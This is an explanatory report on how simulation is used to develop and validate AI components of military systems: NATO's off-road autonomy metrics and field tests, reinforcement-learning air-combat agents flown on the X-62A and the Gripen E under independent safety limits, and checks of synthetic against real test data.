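Here p is the pressure on the soil, c and φ describe the soil's cohesion and internal friction, j is how far the wheel has slid against the soil, and K sets how far the wheel must slide to approach full grip. For a soft soil with c = 4 kilopascals, φ = 25 degrees and K = 2.5 centimetres, under a pressure of 100 kilopascals, the greatest possible grip is about 51 kilopascals. The wheel gets a third of that after 1 centimetre of sliding and 86 per cent after 5 centimetres. A wheel in soft soil therefore has to slip to pull at all. The vehicle gets stuck if even the full grip is less than the resistance of the soil it has to push through.

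### Which parts of the driving software are learned

The group looked at existing open driving software, including Autoware and Apollo, which were built for roads. None met its needs, so it assembled its own NATO Autonomy Stack. The stack is based on a free package for off-road driving, described in Mississippi State University's *NATURE Stack* and publicly available from the repository *avt 341*.

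Most of the NATO stack consists of conventional algorithms. The learned components are concentrated in perception.

| Task | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Finding obstacles | Slope between lidar points | Networks that label camera images and estimate depth |
| Judging the ground | None shown | Network that predicts soil strength from drone images, and one that works from vibration |
| Planning a route | Cheapest path on a grid, or attraction to the goal and repulsion from obstacles | None shown |
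| Steering and speed | Aiming at a point farther along the path, with standard feedback control | None shown |

The soil-strength network takes multispectral, hyperspectral and thermal images from a drone. Its developers train it on field measurements of soil moisture and of the force needed to push a cone into the ground. The route planner uses the resulting soil-strength map to avoid ground that looks too weak. The vibration network learns from the vehicle's motion sensor, apparently so that the vehicle can connect how a surface looks with how rough it is.

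The camera networks can learn from both real and synthetic images. If the synthetic images come from the same simulator that runs the test, the training images and the test may share faults, such as the renderer leaving out mud. The planner can't correct these faults because it works only with the obstacles that the perception system detects.

### Two kinds of metric among the 220

AVT-341's verification and validation team wrote 220 metrics and sorted them into 15 groups of capabilities, such as localisation and following a leader. Some metrics score the vehicle, while others score the simulation by comparing it with a physical run. Jayakumar gives examples of both.

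| Metric | What it asks | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When did the vehicle arrive, how far did it drive, and where and at what heading did it stop? | Vehicle |
| 175 | Did it keep the required distance, path and speed behind its leader? How far out of position was it, and for how long? | Vehicle |
| 3 | Does the simulated position over time match the physical test? | Simulation |
| 5 | Does the simulated speed match? | Simulation |
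| 6 | Do the simulated roll, pitch and yaw match? | Simulation |

A team can fill in metrics 1 and 175 without a field test, but metrics 3, 5 and 6 require driving a real vehicle over a physical copy of the course. A report could therefore contain dozens of scores and no evidence that the simulator is accurate. Jayakumar does not say how many of the 220 metrics are of each kind. The metrics that compare simulated and real runs also need a tolerance, because a simulated path never matches a real one exactly. A difference of 30 centimetres is harmless in a field but may mean a collision on a narrow bridge.

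Metric 11 compares the steering, throttle and brake requests with what the vehicle then does. Combining it with the positions of objects in the scene helps engineers see how quickly the software detected an obstacle and how long it took to react. These times can explain a bad score on metric 1.

### The soft-soil pit from start to score

In the second phase, an uncrewed vehicle follows its leader and has to make a detour through the soft-soil pit. An engineer first describes the pit by its shape, soil type, moisture and strength. The simulated lidar and camera scan it, and the perception software marks obstacles on a grid. The planner draws a path behind the leader, and the controller sends steering and throttle commands. The soil formulas determine how far each wheel sinks and how much it slips, and a detailed model of the vehicle calculates its movement from the forces. The loop then repeats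 from the new position.

At the end, metric 1 records whether the vehicle got through and how long it took, and metric 175 records whether it stayed with its leader. If it lagged, metric 11 may show that the controller was already commanding more throttle, in which case the mud rather than the software caused the lag.

A single run gives one result for one exact soil state, which nobody knows in the field. The group therefore treats many inputs as uncertain, including soil moisture, payload, tyre pressure, fog, dirt on the sensors and the vehicle's starting position. It decides how much each input can vary, gathers data on it and runs the scenario across this variation to produce a distribution of results. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the vehicle might cross in 40 to 60 seconds in 90 runs, take longer in seven and get stuck in three.

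The last step is to compare this distribution with one from physical tests. Without that comparison, the three stuck vehicles reflect only the soil formulas and the chosen moisture range. If the real pit is wetter than that range, the true number could be 30.

### How far the validation went

When Jayakumar presented, the virtual demonstration was still in progress. The group had the scenario, the simulation framework and the driving software, and the slides include simulated runs from all four phases. But validation and a demonstration with vehicles were only steps that "may follow". The slides contain no measurements from a real vehicle on the Loyal Wingman course, so they offer no evidence of how closely the simulation matches real driving there.

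A task group may include a cooperative demonstration of technology or a field trial, according to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024), but AVT-341's demonstration became a separate project. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO AVT Paneli Devam Eden/Yeni Başlayacak Faaliyetler*, an undated list of activities, shows the project as AVT-408, an ongoing cooperative demonstration of autonomous mobility assessment that runs from 2024 to 2026. One would expect AVT-408 to produce the first values for metrics 3, 5 and 6.

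### A real vehicle on gravel and in a rice field

The best published evidence comes from the NATURE stack, the software that AVT-341 built on. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin, Jayakumar and colleagues developed the stack in the MAVS simulator and then ran it on a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle. The task was much simpler than Loyal Wingman, as the vehicle had to drive along a straight lane and avoid one box.

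The first two years took place entirely in simulation. In 3,000 runs, the team compared a conventional lidar method with a neural network trained on thousands of point clouds generated by MAVS. The conventional method coped better with rain, even though the network was tested in the simulator that had produced its training data. The team couldn't check this result outdoors because it couldn't reproduce the rain or dust there. It also found that errors in individual parts, such as the point cloud or the planned path, were poor predictors of whether the vehicle would fail, so good scores on many narrow metrics can't replace complete runs.

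Another 32,400 runs compared three planners. At low speed, two of them hit the box far more often than the third. The box stood exactly in the middle, so left and right were equally good, and these two sometimes chose a side too late. The third planner avoided this fault because its formula penalised changing sides. Engineers can confirm such a fault by reading the algorithm, so the simulation was useful here even without proof that it was accurate.

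In the third year, the team drove the real vehicle 50 times at each of four speeds on a gravel road and repeated the runs in MAVS. The average speeds matched closely and the paths had similar shapes, partly because the researchers had fitted the simulated throttle to the real vehicle's loose response. At the lowest speed, the real vehicle passed the box on the left in 48 of 50 runs, probably because its two satellite receivers were slightly misaligned. When the researchers added a misalignment to the simulation, the simulated vehicle also went left 48 times. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that MAVS would have predicted the behaviour.

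The vehicle failed in 12 of the 200 real runs and in none of the simulated ones. When each speed is considered separately, the difference is clear only at 11 metres per second, because 50 runs per speed are too few to measure a low failure rate precisely. Across all speeds combined, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the real and simulated vehicles were equally likely to fail, all 12 failures would occur in the real runs less than once in 4,000 such comparisons.

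Most of the failures came from the positioning system, which occasionally calculated a wrong heading at startup and sent the vehicle towards the ditch. The simulator didn't include this fault, so no number of simulated runs would have revealed it. Developers can add the fault to the simulator now that it has occurred on a real road.

On soft soil, the simulation made a different kind of error, letting the vehicle drive faster than the real one could. The real tests took place in a recently tilled rice field in Mississippi, where the strength of the ground varied fourfold along the course. The researchers mainly blame ruts 8 to 15 centimetres deep, which the simulation left out. The vehicle also picked up as much as 45 kilograms of mud, and the soil equations described undisturbed ground instead of a ploughed field. The team completed all 50 runs at the lowest speed without a failure, but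 then the field dried out, so it made only four runs at the three higher speeds.

The ruts also held the wheels on course, so the real paths lay closer together in soft soil than on gravel. The simulated paths did too, and the researchers take this as a sign that MAVS distinguishes the two surfaces. But the simulated vehicle had no ruts to run in, so at least part of the similarity had a different cause, which shows why one matching metric is not enough.

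### The older mobility model and its field test

NATO has much more experience in predicting whether a vehicle can physically cross terrain. US Army laboratories developed the NATO Reference Mobility Model in the 1960s and 1970s to compare vehicle designs, and armed forces later used it to choose vehicles and plan operations. The model became hard to adapt, and a task group, AVT-248, began work on a successor in January 2016, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Predicting Mobility in Military Operational Scenarios*.

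The successor is a set of standards and benchmarks that different programs can meet, according to a memorandum from Michigan Technological University. In the standard AMSP-06, NATO (2021) defines it as any simulation that combines terrain data, vehicle dynamics, soil models, autonomous control and a treatment of uncertainty to produce maps of how likely a vehicle is to get through. The U.S. Army says the maps show commanders where a vehicle could drive quickly, slowly or not at all.

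The developers tested their mobility model against a real vehicle three years before NATO published the approach as a standard. In autumn 2018 they took a wheeled vehicle to a test site in Houghton, Michigan, concentrating on soft and marginal ground (Truck & Off-Highway Engineering, 2022). They used measurements from the vehicle both to calibrate their computer models and to check them, which makes the check less independent unless they set some runs aside for it.

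AMSP-06 includes benchmarks for steering, side slopes, climbing, ride quality, obstacles and soft ground. It also has a heading for autonomous vehicles, but the table of contents marks it "Test Data N/A". Besides AVT-408, the Turkish ministry lists AVT-410, a complete demonstration of the new mobility model with "autonomous assist systems", also planned for 2024 to 2026.

### Why grass is harder to validate than mud

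An engineer can measure the force between a wheel and the soil directly. In one common test, the vehicle pulls against a load while instruments record the pull and the slip of its wheels or tracks. AMSP-06 graphs measured and predicted curves together for a tracked carrier on sand, peat bog and snow, so the difference between them is easy to see. A tyre also presses on a very large number of soil grains at once, so their individual positions average out. Predictions can still be wrong, as they were for the Mississippi field, but the researchers there could name the likely reasons and measure the ruts with a ruler.

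There is no such simple comparison for lidar in tall grass. A laser beam widens as it travels. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is 6 centimetres across at 20 metres, so part of it hits one blade, part hits another, and the rest may reach the ground. Carruth and colleagues point out that game engines omit this widening. The error may be negligible for the solid surfaces of a city street but can be large in vegetation. MAVS models the widening by representing each pulse with many rays.

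In practice, engineers can check the result only by comparing statistics, such as how deep into the grass the beam usually gets, because a point-by-point check would require recording the position of every blade and keeping the blades still in the wind. Even if the statistics agree, the simulated points may form patterns that real grass never makes, and a neural network may depend on those patterns.

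The correct answer is also harder to determine. The software has to decide whether the vehicle can drive through the plants, which depends on how thick the stems are and whether a rock lies behind them. The surest way to find out is to drive through, but that flattens the plants, so the test cannot be repeated exactly. In a simulation the correct answer is always available, but only because a designer decided which bushes would stop a vehicle.

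Conventional software avoids the question by being cautious. The lidar method in NATURE divides the ground into squares half a metre wide and marks a square as an obstacle if

(highest point − lowest point) / 0.5 metres > 1

Anything taller than half a metre therefore counts as an obstacle, whether it is concrete or grass. A vehicle that has to cross a meadow needs a better way to identify obstacles, and a learned component is the obvious candidate. The stack thus most needs its learned perception in the tall-grass segment of Loyal Wingman, where the simulated sensor data are hardest to validate. In an abstract published by SPIE, the developers of NATURE list distinguishing passable from impassable plants as a remaining difficulty of off-road driving. Goodin and Jayakumar have also worked on this problem in *Integrated Perception and Planning for Autonomous Navigation through Vegetated Terrains*,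 a project at the US Army-funded Automotive Research Center.

### Digital twins and newer field tests

A digital twin is a simulated copy of one particular vehicle. *ART/ATK* (2022) describes a platform that pairs a one-sixth-scale vehicle with a digital twin in the simulator Chrono. Researchers can run the same algorithms on both, even using the same processors, and compare the results. This makes comparisons like AVT-341's metrics 3, 5 and 6 cheap enough to repeat often.

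A small vehicle is less suitable for validating soil models. A one-sixth scale copy made of the same materials has 1/216 of the weight on 1/36 of the contact area, so it exerts a sixth of the ground pressure and could cross mud that would trap the original. The platform's developers planned to add a full-sized electric car.

*Autonomy Oriented Digital Twins for Real2Sim2Real Autoware Deployment* (2024) covers digital twins of vehicles at several scales and reports the first off-road use of Autoware, one of the packages that AVT-341 had considered. The vehicle mapped an unknown area, recorded a path through it and then followed that path autonomously. This tests localisation and steering, but the vehicle doesn't have to judge soft soil or tall grass because the path is already known to be passable.

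Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, has tested its driving software in real terrain. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas et al., 2026) reports experiments with a tracked Milrem Themis that maps its surroundings with its own sensors and doesn't need precise satellite positioning. Such a vehicle should be less prone to the heading errors that caused most of the failures in Mississippi. Field experiments with it could also supply the measured sensor data from forest and undergrowth that vegetation simulators need.

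In Austria, a NATO partner but not a member, a project described by the research funding agency FFG uses AI to search for combinations of terrain, obstacles, weather, light and other vehicles that make an uncrewed vehicle fail in simulation. Such a search will also find failures that exist only in the simulator, for example where the virtual grass is unrealistically dense. But a team that can do only 50 physical runs could use them on the situations the search finds, which would test both the vehicle and the simulator.

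## Air-combat software trained in simulation and flown on real aircraft

In NATO's off-road driving software, learned components assess the ground while conventional algorithms steer. Air-combat researchers have gone further and let a learned component fly a fighter. Its errors can build up, because if it pulls too hard, the aircraft ends up in a different place and every later decision starts from there. A detector's errors don't build up this way, since missing a tank in one image doesn't change the next image.

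Two programmes have flown air-combat software, which researchers call an agent, on crewed fighters. The US defence research agency DARPA started Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019, held simulated dogfights in 2020, and began flying agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022. In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's agent Centaur on a Gripen E in 2025.

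### How an agent learns to dogfight

Both programmes use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward instead of from labelled examples. The most detailed accounts concern the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, in which eight teams entered agents to fly simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built around the open-source flight model JSBSim. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second.

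The simulation repeats a loop 50 times per simulated second. The agent, which is a neural network, receives the state, including the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. It responds with an action made up of four numbers, which set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. JSBSim then calculates how these commands move the aircraft.

The reward depends on damage to the opponent. The simulator fires no bullets. An aircraft scores whenever its opponent is inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres):

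damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

This gives 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. An aircraft loses when it drops below 1,000 feet or its health reaches zero.

An agent early in training almost never gets its opponent into such a narrow cone, so it would receive no reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for pointing at the opponent and getting behind it, and penalties for flying too low. DeMay and colleagues warn that such additions can encourage unintended behaviour. APL preferred to start its own agent on easier tasks and make them harder as the agent improved.

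The training program adjusts the network to increase the sum of future rewards, counting later ones less. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the sum is

value = r₀ + 0.99 × r₁ + 0.99² × r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ at the next, and so on. With 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 61 per cent of its full value and a reward five seconds away for only 8 per cent. That is short-sighted in a fight that can last five minutes. Lockheed trained three networks with different styles of flying and a fourth that chose between them. The fourth network made only ten choices a second, so the same formula let it look five times as far ahead.

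An agent also needs opponents to train against. APL's program used self-play, in which the newest version of its agent fought a library of frozen earlier versions. Once the newest version won often enough, the program added a copy of it to the library and continued. Lockheed combined self-play with thirty other opponents, some of them imitations of competitors' agents, and chose the difficult ones more often. Training one of its flying networks took up to a month.

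Lockheed also varied the starting positions, speeds and attitudes. A developer who plans to fly the agent on a real aircraft can vary the simulated aircraft too, for example by making it slightly heavier in one fight and its engine slower to respond in the next. This is domain randomisation applied to physics instead of images. Teams in the AlphaDogfight Trials had little reason to do this, because every match used the same flight model. *Autonomy for the World*, the American company Shield AI's account of its later work on the X-62A, doesn't mention whether its engineers varied the aircraft in this way.

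### What the simulator made easier

Shield AI's agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day. Even at one minute each, a million of them would take almost two years of continuous flying.

The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, without sensor noise. In the August 2020 final, the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual reality headset, 5 to 0, mainly with very accurate head-on gun attacks. DeMay and colleagues concede that such perfect information was unrealistic. At 3,000 feet, the scoring cone reaches only 52 feet to either side of its centre line, so a modest error in the opponent's position would have spoiled many of these attacks.

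Delay has a similar effect. A simulator can pass on observations and commands instantly, but on an aircraft the sensors, computers and control surfaces all take time. An opponent crossing at 800 feet per second moves 80 feet in a tenth of a second, which is enough to leave the cone. An agent can learn to allow for the delay if its simulator includes it.

The agents trained and competed on the same aerodynamic equations, but no real F-16 follows those equations perfectly, and very small differences can matter. Pope and colleagues found that their networks' outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently. Over thousands of steps, these differences moved the simulated aircraft onto another path and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places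 and the commands to two. A gust of wind or a slightly wrong drag figure is a far larger disturbance, although an agent that sees its new position at every step can correct for some of it.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a US Air Force test pilot describes the steps before each ACE flight. Teams first ran the agent's software with a simulated aircraft, then did hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run the agent on real aircraft hardware but still simulate the flight. These hardware tests can expose delays and rounding differences like those Lockheed found.

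Shield AI set pass marks for its agent before live flight. The agent had to shoot down more than 90 per cent of its opponents when it started from an advantageous position, and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its fights when it started from a disadvantageous one. The company also scored how smoothly the agent used the controls.

The programme had planned to fly small uncrewed aircraft next. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron says the X-62A let the team skip this stage and save a year or more. Engineers can program the X-62A to handle like other aircraft, and AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that it imitated an F-16 in these tests. That may have made the transfer from simulation easier than it would be on an ordinary fighter.

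In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew their own agents on the X-62A over several days. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In September 2023, a crewed F-16 replaced the simulated opponents. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and only later flew nose-to-nose attacks. In those attacks, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

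### Safety limits outside the agent

Engineers normally verify flight-critical software before anyone flies with it. They could not do this for the agents, because a neural network has no list of rules to inspect and a dogfight has too many possible states to test them all. The X-62A could still fly because an older, conventional system could overrule the agent.

According to The Air Current, this system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the software at any time. Engineers left these "safety trips" unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that every test therefore counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary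 flying in an F-16.

A simplified example shows why this works without any knowledge of the agent. Suppose that a safety system has to keep an aircraft above a minimum height. If the aircraft dives at an angle γ and then pulls out with a load of n times gravity, it loses roughly

height lost = speed² / (g × (n − 1)) × (1 − cos γ)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 250 metres per second and a load of 5, pulling out of a 30-degree dive takes about 210 metres, and pulling out of a 60-degree dive takes about 800. The system can intervene at the right height by measuring speed and angle, whatever caused the agent to dive. Engineers have to verify only the measurements, the calculation and the recovery, which is a task they know how to do.

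The F-16's own flight control system is another conventional layer. *Search* explains that the airframe is unstable without it and that a pilot's stick movement is only a request to this system. The ACE agents also used stick, rudder and throttle, so they never had to stabilize the aircraft themselves. The control system probably also reduced the sim-to-real gap by correcting for small aerodynamic differences before they affected the flight path.

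Safety limits work best for quantities that an aircraft can measure about itself. Shield AI's rules also ended an engagement if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. That rule is easy to apply when the other aircraft reports its position, but an enemy would not do so. This kind of safety layer also can't detect whether the agent has chosen a poor tactic or the wrong target.

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch in the dogfights, but doesn't mention whether the safety system ever tripped automatically. A count of automatic trips would be useful, because an agent that kept causing them would not be much use in combat, even if it was safe to test.

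### What differed in the air

Hefron said that the first flights brought no major problems but showed some differences from the simulated results. In its statement, DARPA did not specify what the differences were or how large they were. Shield AI also writes that simulation and flight did not match exactly. In one case it describes, test pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun attack. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately.

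A more accurate flight model would probably not have prevented this. In a simulation, an agent loses nothing by rushing towards another aircraft unless the reward penalizes doing so. The 2020 competition gave the most damage at a separation of 500 feet and set the minimum altitude at 1,000 feet, while Shield AI's live rules required 1,000 feet of separation and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. An agent trained only for the competition would have learned to seek positions that the live rules prohibited.

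Engineers made such corrections between flights. Kohler reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, but does not say how many of those lines were in the agents. AFRL reports that engineers could swap one agent for another on the aircraft within minutes.

Engineers can also use test flights to correct the simulator. Lockheed Martin later tested an agent for evading missiles, first in simulation, then in an F-16 simulator, and finally on the X-62A. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the company's engineers reproduced the agent's real behaviour in simulation and tested updates within hours. This should make the simulator more accurate for the manoeuvres already flown, but engineers would need to test a new kind of manoeuvre to find out whether it has improved more generally.

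### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish flights involved combat beyond visual range, which is fought with missiles at long distances. Small errors in the simulated aerodynamics probably matter less there than in a gun attack, but errors in the simulated radar or missile matter more, because the agent has to decide when to turn away and when to shoot.

GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports, citing Helsing's website, that the agent, Centaur, uses reinforcement learning. A reposted news report, *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025), quotes a Helsing vice president as saying that Centaur practised against itself in a Gripen simulator. The company equated this practice with 50 years of human pilot experience, which could mean about 10,000 hours for a pilot who flies 200 hours a year, or 438,000 hours of non-stop flying.

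Helsing's AI agent Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The flights were over the Baltic, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. In the third, the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data, and that Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled when the pilot should fire simulated missiles. The pilot could take back control.

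According to Saab's press release, published by ASDNews as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes switched off the data from command and control. These variations were useful because an agent that had memorised one opening or relied on outside data would have done badly. The release gives no success rate.

Accounts of the Centaur flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot carried out the agent's commands. Saab and Helsing describe three real flights in which Centaur had control. In the first two, a real Gripen may have flown against a simulated opponent.

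### Real sensors and ordinary fighters in 2026

In the 2023 dogfights, the X-62A's agent kept one of the simulator's biggest advantages, because it did not rely on sensors for data about its opponent. According to Search, the data came from the opponent itself, as a list of fewer than 100 numbers. The flights therefore tested the agents' flying but hardly tested how they coped with poor information.

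In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find their target. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. Such sensors measure direction well but not distance, and they can lose a target that contrasts little with the sky. The flights are the best evidence so far that an agent on the X-62A can work with real sensor data, although reaching an intercept position is simpler than winning a fight.

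Researchers disagree about how to prepare agents for such sensors. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that an agent keeps more of its skill on a real aircraft if the simulator closely matches that aircraft and its sensors and weapons. Search considers copying sensor performance exactly a losing strategy, because software updates keep changing that performance. He built Tunnel, a very simple simulator in which an F-16 flies down a corridor and researchers can change the sensors in days.

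Both arguments have some merit. An F-16's aerodynamics change little over the years, so an accurate flight model stays useful. Wide variation is probably more useful for simulating sensors, because a radar may behave differently after its next update. But Search's trial took place entirely in simulation, so it doesn't show that agents trained this way would work outside it.

DARPA has also moved beyond its one special aircraft, announcing in July that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an add-on kit (DARPA, 2026). The kit left the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can turn the agent on and off with a switch.

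Saab announced in November 2026 that it had developed its own AI agents and flown them on a Gripen E beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes the agents as trained in simulation. Sällström's *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* (2026) reports that they could later advise pilots or control uncrewed aircraft accompanying crewed fighters.

### Set engagements and real enemies

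The flights in both countries showed that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter through agreed engagements, within safety limits and with a pilot ready to take over. Hefron told Defense News that DARPA's purpose was to show that agents can be tested safely in air combat, according to SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight*.

The flights did not show how reliably an agent would defeat an enemy. Neither Kohler nor DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) gives the results of the 2023 dogfights. The opposing pilots were colleagues who followed safety rules and, in the X-62A flights, supplied their own position. An enemy would jam the radar, bring other aircraft and try manoeuvres that had never come up in self-play. Pope and colleagues found that, even in simulation, the performance of each of their three flying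 networks depended on the opponent and the starting position.

The weapons were also simulated, so a program decided which shots would have hit. As in electronic warfare, the agent was tested partly against the same simulation it had learned from. If the simulated missiles fly farther than real ones would, the agent learns to shoot too early, and the test still counts those shots as hits.

The number of flights is also small. Even 21 faultless flights by one unchanged agent would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. In ACE, the software kept changing and several companies took turns flying theirs. Almost all public information about the flights comes from the developers and the agencies that paid them. They have published much less than the researchers who drove an off-road vehicle 200 times on gravel and compared each speed with simulation.

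In a more informative test, the testers would freeze one agent and let it use only its own sensors. Pilots from outside the programme would try to beat it by any means the safety rules allow, and the testers would publish every result, including the safety trips. With the X-62A's safety system, they could do this without verifying the agent first. The Test Pilot School has received more than 30 proposals for X-62A experiments in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years but had planned to select only three, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

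## Whether a synthetic test set gives the same verdict as a real one

Air forces can check a simulator against real flights, though this is very expensive. Many other developers have so few real recordings that they are tempted to test on synthetic data as well as train on it. They then need to know whether a synthetic test would lead to the same decision as a real one, such as which of two models to use.

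Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), a white paper that the defence company wrote with the British AI firm Faculty, is a rare attempt to use defence data to check whether synthetic and real test sets give the same result, with published numbers. The two firms released it in March 2026, according to ADS Advance's *Thales and Faculty evaluate synthetic data assurance for Defence AI* (2026). Both sell assurance services, so they benefit if customers conclude that synthetic data needs more checking. But they also published figures in which the synthetic data did badly, which readers can judge for themselves.

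### Twenty-eight real targets

A model has to decide whether each acoustic image contains a certain object. The firms don't name the object, though their figures label the two classes "cylinder" and "clutter". They had only 28 real images with the object and about 1,250 without it. They also had about 1,250 synthetic images of each kind, rendered in Blender and then altered by a generative adversarial network to look more like real recordings.

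Their first check compares image statistics. An image consists of coarse patterns, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and fine ones, such as grain. The spectral centroid is the average frequency of these patterns, weighted by their strength:

spectral centroid = sum of (frequency × strength) / sum of strengths

An image with equally strong patterns at 2 and 10 cycles per image width has a centroid of 6. Halving the strength of the finer pattern lowers it to about 4.7. The synthetic images typically had a much lower centroid than the real ones, with or without the object, so they lacked fine detail. They were also more uniform according to a second statistic, which compares the brightness of pixels a fixed distance apart. The network may have repeated patches of texture, or the images may just have contained less noise and clutter. Thales points out that such differences suggest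 what to improve but don't prove that the images are bad for training.

For the second check, the team trained a small network, ResNet18, on six mixtures of images and tested each version on real and synthetic images separately. It used two scores. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) measures how well a model ranks images with the object above the others, whatever the alarm threshold. The F2 score depends on one threshold:

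F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × missed targets + false alarms)

A missed target therefore counts as much as four false alarms. The "altered copies" in the table are rotated, mirrored and slightly noisy versions of the real targets.

| Training images | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
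| Mixed, 11 real targets, 1,251 real clutter images | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mixed, 11 real targets, 12 real clutter images | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Mixed, altered copies of real targets | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Same, fewer synthetic images | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Real only, with altered copies | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The firms look mainly at the difference between the real and synthetic scores, which should be near zero if the synthetic data are good. These data fail by that standard. But a small difference doesn't by itself show that the data are good. The model trained only on real images has a difference of just 0.03 in PR AUC because it did poorly on both tests.

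A developer choosing between the six models would care more about their order. Ranking them by PR AUC gives much the same order on synthetic and real images, with a Spearman coefficient of about 0.88. Ranking them by F2 gives a coefficient of about −0.67, so the order is largely reversed. The model that scored 1.00 on synthetic images scored 0.58 on real ones, and the best model on real images had the lowest synthetic score.

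The model trained only on synthetic images ranked the real images better than any other model, yet its F2 score on them was 0.17. It was validated only on synthetic images, so the team presumably set its alarm threshold on them too, and that threshold was wrong for real images. A few real images might have been enough to correct it.

These rankings are fragile because training used 11 of the 28 real targets, leaving at most 17 for validation and testing combined. If eight of those were in the test set, missing one would lower recall by 12.5 percentage points.

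Thales sensibly suggests a way to work around the shortage. A laboratory could first learn to make synthetic images that leave out the object, because it has more than a thousand real images of that kind to compare them with. Once it can't tell the synthetic images from the real ones, it only has to check the object itself.

### What the distance measures compare

Training six models after every change to a renderer is slow, so developers look for a number they can calculate from the images alone.

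Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding patches in two images, and gives identical images a score of 1. It suits matched pairs, like the measured and simulated radar images in SAMPLE. Without matched pairs the score means little, because it falls if a rendered tank stands ten pixels to the left of the real one, even though the image is just as good for training. Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025), in *SDQM*, a study with a co-author at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, consider SSIM unhelpful for comparing whole collections of images. But Dale and colleagues, whom Heslinga and colleagues cite, rate it the best measure for comparing raw images.

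The Fréchet inception distance needs no pairs, because it compares only the mean and spread of each set's network features. For a single feature, it is

distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)²

The full formula also accounts for how features vary together, but for nothing else about their distribution. Suppose a feature equals 3 in half of the real images and 7 in the other half, giving a mean of 5 and a spread of 2. If the values in the synthetic images formed a single hump centred on 5 with the same spread, the distance would be zero, although no real image has a value near 5.

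The result also depends on the network used to calculate the distance. Bench and Thomas (2025), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Model-Based Synthetic Image Quality Metrics*, warn that the quality of the network's features considerably affects how far the distance can be trusted. A network trained on photographs of dogs and cars may have no useful feature for the acoustic shadow of a mine. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports that even for ordinary pictures, the distance calculated with the usual network does not agree well with human judgement.

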